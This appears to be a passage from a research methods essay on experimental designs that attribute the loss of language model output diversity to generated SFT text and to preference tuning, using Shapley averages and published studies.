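The smallest useful version has four arms and one round. It crosses human and generated SFT text with the presence or absence of preference tuning. The diversity scores in this example are invented:

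| SFT text | No preference step | Preference tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 80 | 55 |
| Generated | 50 | 40 |

The model with both generated text and preference tuning is 40 points less diverse than the model with neither. If we count preference tuning first, it accounts for 80 − 55 = 25 points and generated text for the remaining 15. If we count generated text first, it accounts for 80 − 50 = 30 points and preference tuning for the remaining 10.

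The Shapley average, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, gives each cause its average over all possible orders:

preference tuning = ½ [(80 − 55) + (50 − 40)] = 17.5

generated text = ½ [(80 − 50) + (55 − 40)] = 22.5

The two figures add up to the total loss of 40. With three causes, each present or absent, the experiment would need eight arms and an average over the six orders in which the causes can be added.

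If the separate losses of 25 and 30 points added up, the total loss would be 55 points and the score would be 25. The actual score is 40, so the interaction is +15. The two causes overlap, perhaps because both remove the same unusual answers. A negative interaction would mean that the two causes together reduced diversity by more than the sum of their separate effects.

The Shapley average divides the overlap equally, taking 7.5 points from each separate effect. This convention for sharing credit doesn't predict what would happen if a developer removed one cause. A developer who will keep using generated text would gain 10 points by dropping preference tuning, not the 17.5 that the Shapley average assigns to it. The counterfactual definition used earlier, which compares the finished model with one that skipped a single step, gives the same 10 points for preference tuning, and 15 for generated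 text.

The size of the interaction also depends on whether the scale is additive or multiplicative. In this example, preference tuning preserves 69% of the diversity of a model trained on human text, and training on generated text instead of human text preserves 62.5% without preference tuning. If these proportions multiplied, the model with both would score about 34, so the interaction on the multiplicative scale is about +6 instead of +15. Researchers should therefore choose the scale before they see the results.

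A fifth arm, with human text and shuffled labels, would be the most useful addition. It would divide the 25-point effect of preference tuning into a part due to the labels and a part due to the training procedure.

### Why checkpoints give only one order

Suppose a developer publishes the checkpoints of the model that had both generated text and preference tuning. It scores 50 after SFT and 40 after preference tuning, so comparing the two checkpoints attributes a 10-point loss to preference tuning. Obtaining the 25-point figure requires a model preference-tuned after SFT on human text, which this training run would not produce no matter how many checkpoints the developer saved.

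The sequence doesn't isolate the 30-point effect of generated text either, because the checkpoint before SFT is the base model. If the base model scored 95, the score would drop 45 points at SFT, but 15 of those points would have been lost even with fine-tuning on human text. The Olmo 3 lineages have the same limitation, and Karouzos and colleagues recommend testing changes to the data directly.

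The order in which Shapley averaging counts the steps is also different from the order of training. The averaging uses only models with and without each step, so it does not require a model that went through preference tuning before SFT. Changing the order of training can produce a different model. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on human summaries of news articles and of Reddit posts. A judge preferred the model's news summaries to human ones 56% of the time when the Reddit summaries came last in training, and 35% of the time when the news summaries did. A researcher who wants to know whether training order affects diversity would need to add it to the experiment as another factor.

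### What the arms must have in common

A contrast isolates one cause only if the arms are alike in other respects that affect diversity:

| What to match | Reason |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Some requests allow more varied answers than others |
| Training tokens and passes over the data | Extra training can narrow output by itself |
| Starting weights | A model that is already narrow has less diversity to lose |
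| Answer quality, or KL distance from the starting model | Errors can count as variety, and a model that barely changed will keep its diversity |
| Output format | Chat templates, written reasoning and answer length can change the score |
| Evaluation sampler | Temperature and truncation affect how varied the answers are |
| Separate random seeds for each request | Shared random draws can put the same phrase in many answers and, if reused, cause a fast collapse |
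| Repeated training runs | Chance differences between runs can look like effects |

Matching both prompts and tokens is hard because models write more than people do. In the data that Schaffelder and Gatt used, generated answers were about three times as long as human ones. If both arms use the same prompts, the generated arm therefore has about three times as much text. Removing prompts from that arm until the amounts of text match would leave it with about a third as many prompts as the human arm. One solution is to sample several answers from the teacher and keep the one closest in length to the human answer. This selection may itself change the distribution of the teacher's answers, so every generated arm needs the same rule.

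Quality and KL distance raise a different problem because the training steps under study change them. If preference tuning removes bad answers, comparing only models of equal quality would hide part of its effect. Researchers should first report the contrast after equal amounts of training, then compare diversity among acceptable answers. They can also compare checkpoints at the same KL distance from the starting model to show how much each method reduces diversity for a given amount of change.

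Sampling more answers from one trained model makes its score more precise but doesn't show how much another training run would differ. If scores vary between runs with standard deviation s, and each arm has n runs, the standard errors are

Shapley average: s / √n

interaction: 2s / √n

If s is 5 points and each arm has one run, the standard error of the interaction is 10, and chance could easily produce the +15 in the example. Three runs per arm reduce the standard error to about 5.8.

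Differences between random seeds can be as large as the effect being measured, as *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) found in a factorial experiment on tool use by small language models. The experiment crossed the variety of the training data with the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. On one measure, runs of the same arm with different seeds differed by 0.024, which was as large as the whole effect of the learning rate when the data was varied. The experiment also involved 36 statistical tests, so the researchers corrected for the false positives that so many tests would produce. A 24-arm diversity experiment would need a similar correction, or a short list of contrasts chosen in advance.

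### How near published designs come

No published experiment appears to cross all three factors with diversity as the outcome. The domain-shift study by Karouzos and colleagues comes closest. It crossed four kinds of SFT text with several preference methods, all starting from the Llama 3.1 8B base model. The researchers sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 news articles at a temperature of 1.0. The mean embedding distances between summaries of the same article were:

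| SFT text | No preference step | DPO | GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human summaries of Reddit posts | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Human summaries of news | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Both kinds of human summary | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| A teacher's summaries of news | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

The top and bottom rows can be treated as a four-arm experiment. DPO then lowers diversity by 0.22 if counted first and not at all if counted second, so its Shapley average is 0.11. The teacher's text accounts for 0.28. But those rows differ in subject matter as well as in who wrote the summaries. Human summaries of news are a better match for the teacher's, and when that row replaces the top one, DPO accounts for none of the loss and the teacher's text accounts for 0.23.

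Neither calculation is a fair test of DPO. After SFT on human news summaries, DPO raised the judge's preference for the model's Reddit summaries over human ones only from 66% to 68%, compared with a rise from 60% to 90% after SFT on Reddit summaries. A training step that barely changes a model's performance will probably have little effect on its diversity. Quality is also a problem in the top row, where the judge preferred the model's news summaries only 36% of the time before DPO. Some of the diversity score of 0.46 may therefore come from poor summaries.

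The preference data also changed with the SFT text. The three human-text rows used people's preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. In the teacher row, the teacher's summary was always the preferred answer and the original human summary was always the rejected one, so DPO trained the model away from human writing. Two more arms would help separate the two effects, one applying the human preference pairs after SFT on the teacher's text and the other applying the teacher's pairs after SFT on human news summaries. The study also has no shuffled labels, no later rounds and no reported repeats.

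Karouzos and colleagues attribute the higher diversity of the reinforcement learning methods, GRPO and PPO, in the teacher row partly to the KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its reference. But if the reference was the model after SFT, which had a diversity of 0.07, the penalty would have held diversity down instead of raising it to 0.25 or 0.22. The increase may have come from training on the model's own samples, or from instability, which the researchers suspect in their PPO runs. With SFT on Reddit summaries, PPO lost more diversity than DPO, so the results don't support the claim that online methods generally preserve diversity.

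Other studies each cover one factor. Schaffelder and Gatt varied the source of the SFT text, but didn't include a preference step or further rounds. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* includes real and shuffled preference weights but doesn't measure diversity. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) also has a shuffled-label arm with matched training, but its outcome measure is safety.

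Experiments on retraining loops have varied the number of rounds and how text is selected. Zhang and colleagues varied the share of selected data in their two-model loops, but they measured reward instead of diversity. Roe and colleagues came closer to crossing rounds with preference tuning, but they tracked the growth of a trait.

### What outsiders can learn about closed models

People outside a company can't choose the training data of a closed model, so they can't run these contrasts on it. They can sample its answers, measure their diversity and repeat the test on each release. Gu and colleagues designed their eigenvalue measure for this situation, since it requires only embeddings of the model's output. To compare samples of different sizes, they use

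log det(G + δI) − m log n

where n is the number of answers, m is the length of each embedding, G is the m × m matrix built from the embeddings, and δ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The method assumes more answers than embedding dimensions, so an embedding with 768 numbers requires at least 769 answers. A sustained fall would be evidence that output had narrowed, but preference tuning, distillation and recursive training could all produce it.

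An unusual phrase can be a clue to which teacher's text a model was trained on. In the domain-shift study, a stock frame beginning "The article discusses" appeared in about 10% of the student's summaries and 10.5% of the teacher's, but in only about 0.2% of human ones. If an outsider found a similar match between a closed model and a suspected teacher, it would be some evidence that the closed model was trained on the teacher's text. The phrase alone would not show whether that text came from deliberate distillation or from web pages in the pretraining corpus.

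The largest comparison of releases is *What and Whose Knowledge?*, in which Wright, Masud and colleagues tested 27 Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI models, released from late 2022 to 2025, on 155 topics. Each model answered 200 differently worded prompts per topic. The researchers divided the answers into about 70 million claims, grouped claims with the same meaning, and calculated an effective number of distinct claims.

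Newer models generally made more varied claims, except in the Qwen family, and the researchers call the overall increase substantial. But every model made less varied claims than the top Google results for the same topics. GPT-5, the most varied model, averaged 2,621 effective claims per topic, compared with 3,110 for search, which was 18.7% more diverse. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) describes GPT-5 as at least 18.7% less varied than search, but the correct figure is 15.7%.

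The increase over time doesn't rule out a loss from recursive training, because companies change many things between releases. They may use a new corpus, different teacher models or a different preference-tuning recipe, and newer models may write longer answers that go beyond the most common claims. As an invented example, suppose generated text in the corpus reduced a new release's diversity by 200 effective claims while other changes added 500. The series would still show a gain of 300. Qwen's lack of improvement is equally weak evidence that recursive training harmed it.

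The series also does not measure the effect of recursion, because a new release is not simply the previous model retrained on its own output, and the amount of generated text in each corpus is mostly unknown. The older models probably learned from a web with little generated text.

How a company deploys a model can also change the result. When Wright and colleagues gave models passages from web search results, the average rose by 656 effective claims, from about 940, with no change to the weights. Outsiders who test a chatbot through its ordinary interface should therefore check whether it searches the web. The measure counts false claims as well as true ones, so errors may account for part of a difference between models.

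If a developer confirmed that two releases shared a pretrained base model, outsiders could rule out the pretraining corpus as a cause of any difference between them. They would still need to know which SFT data and preference labels had changed before they could divide the difference among the remaining causes.
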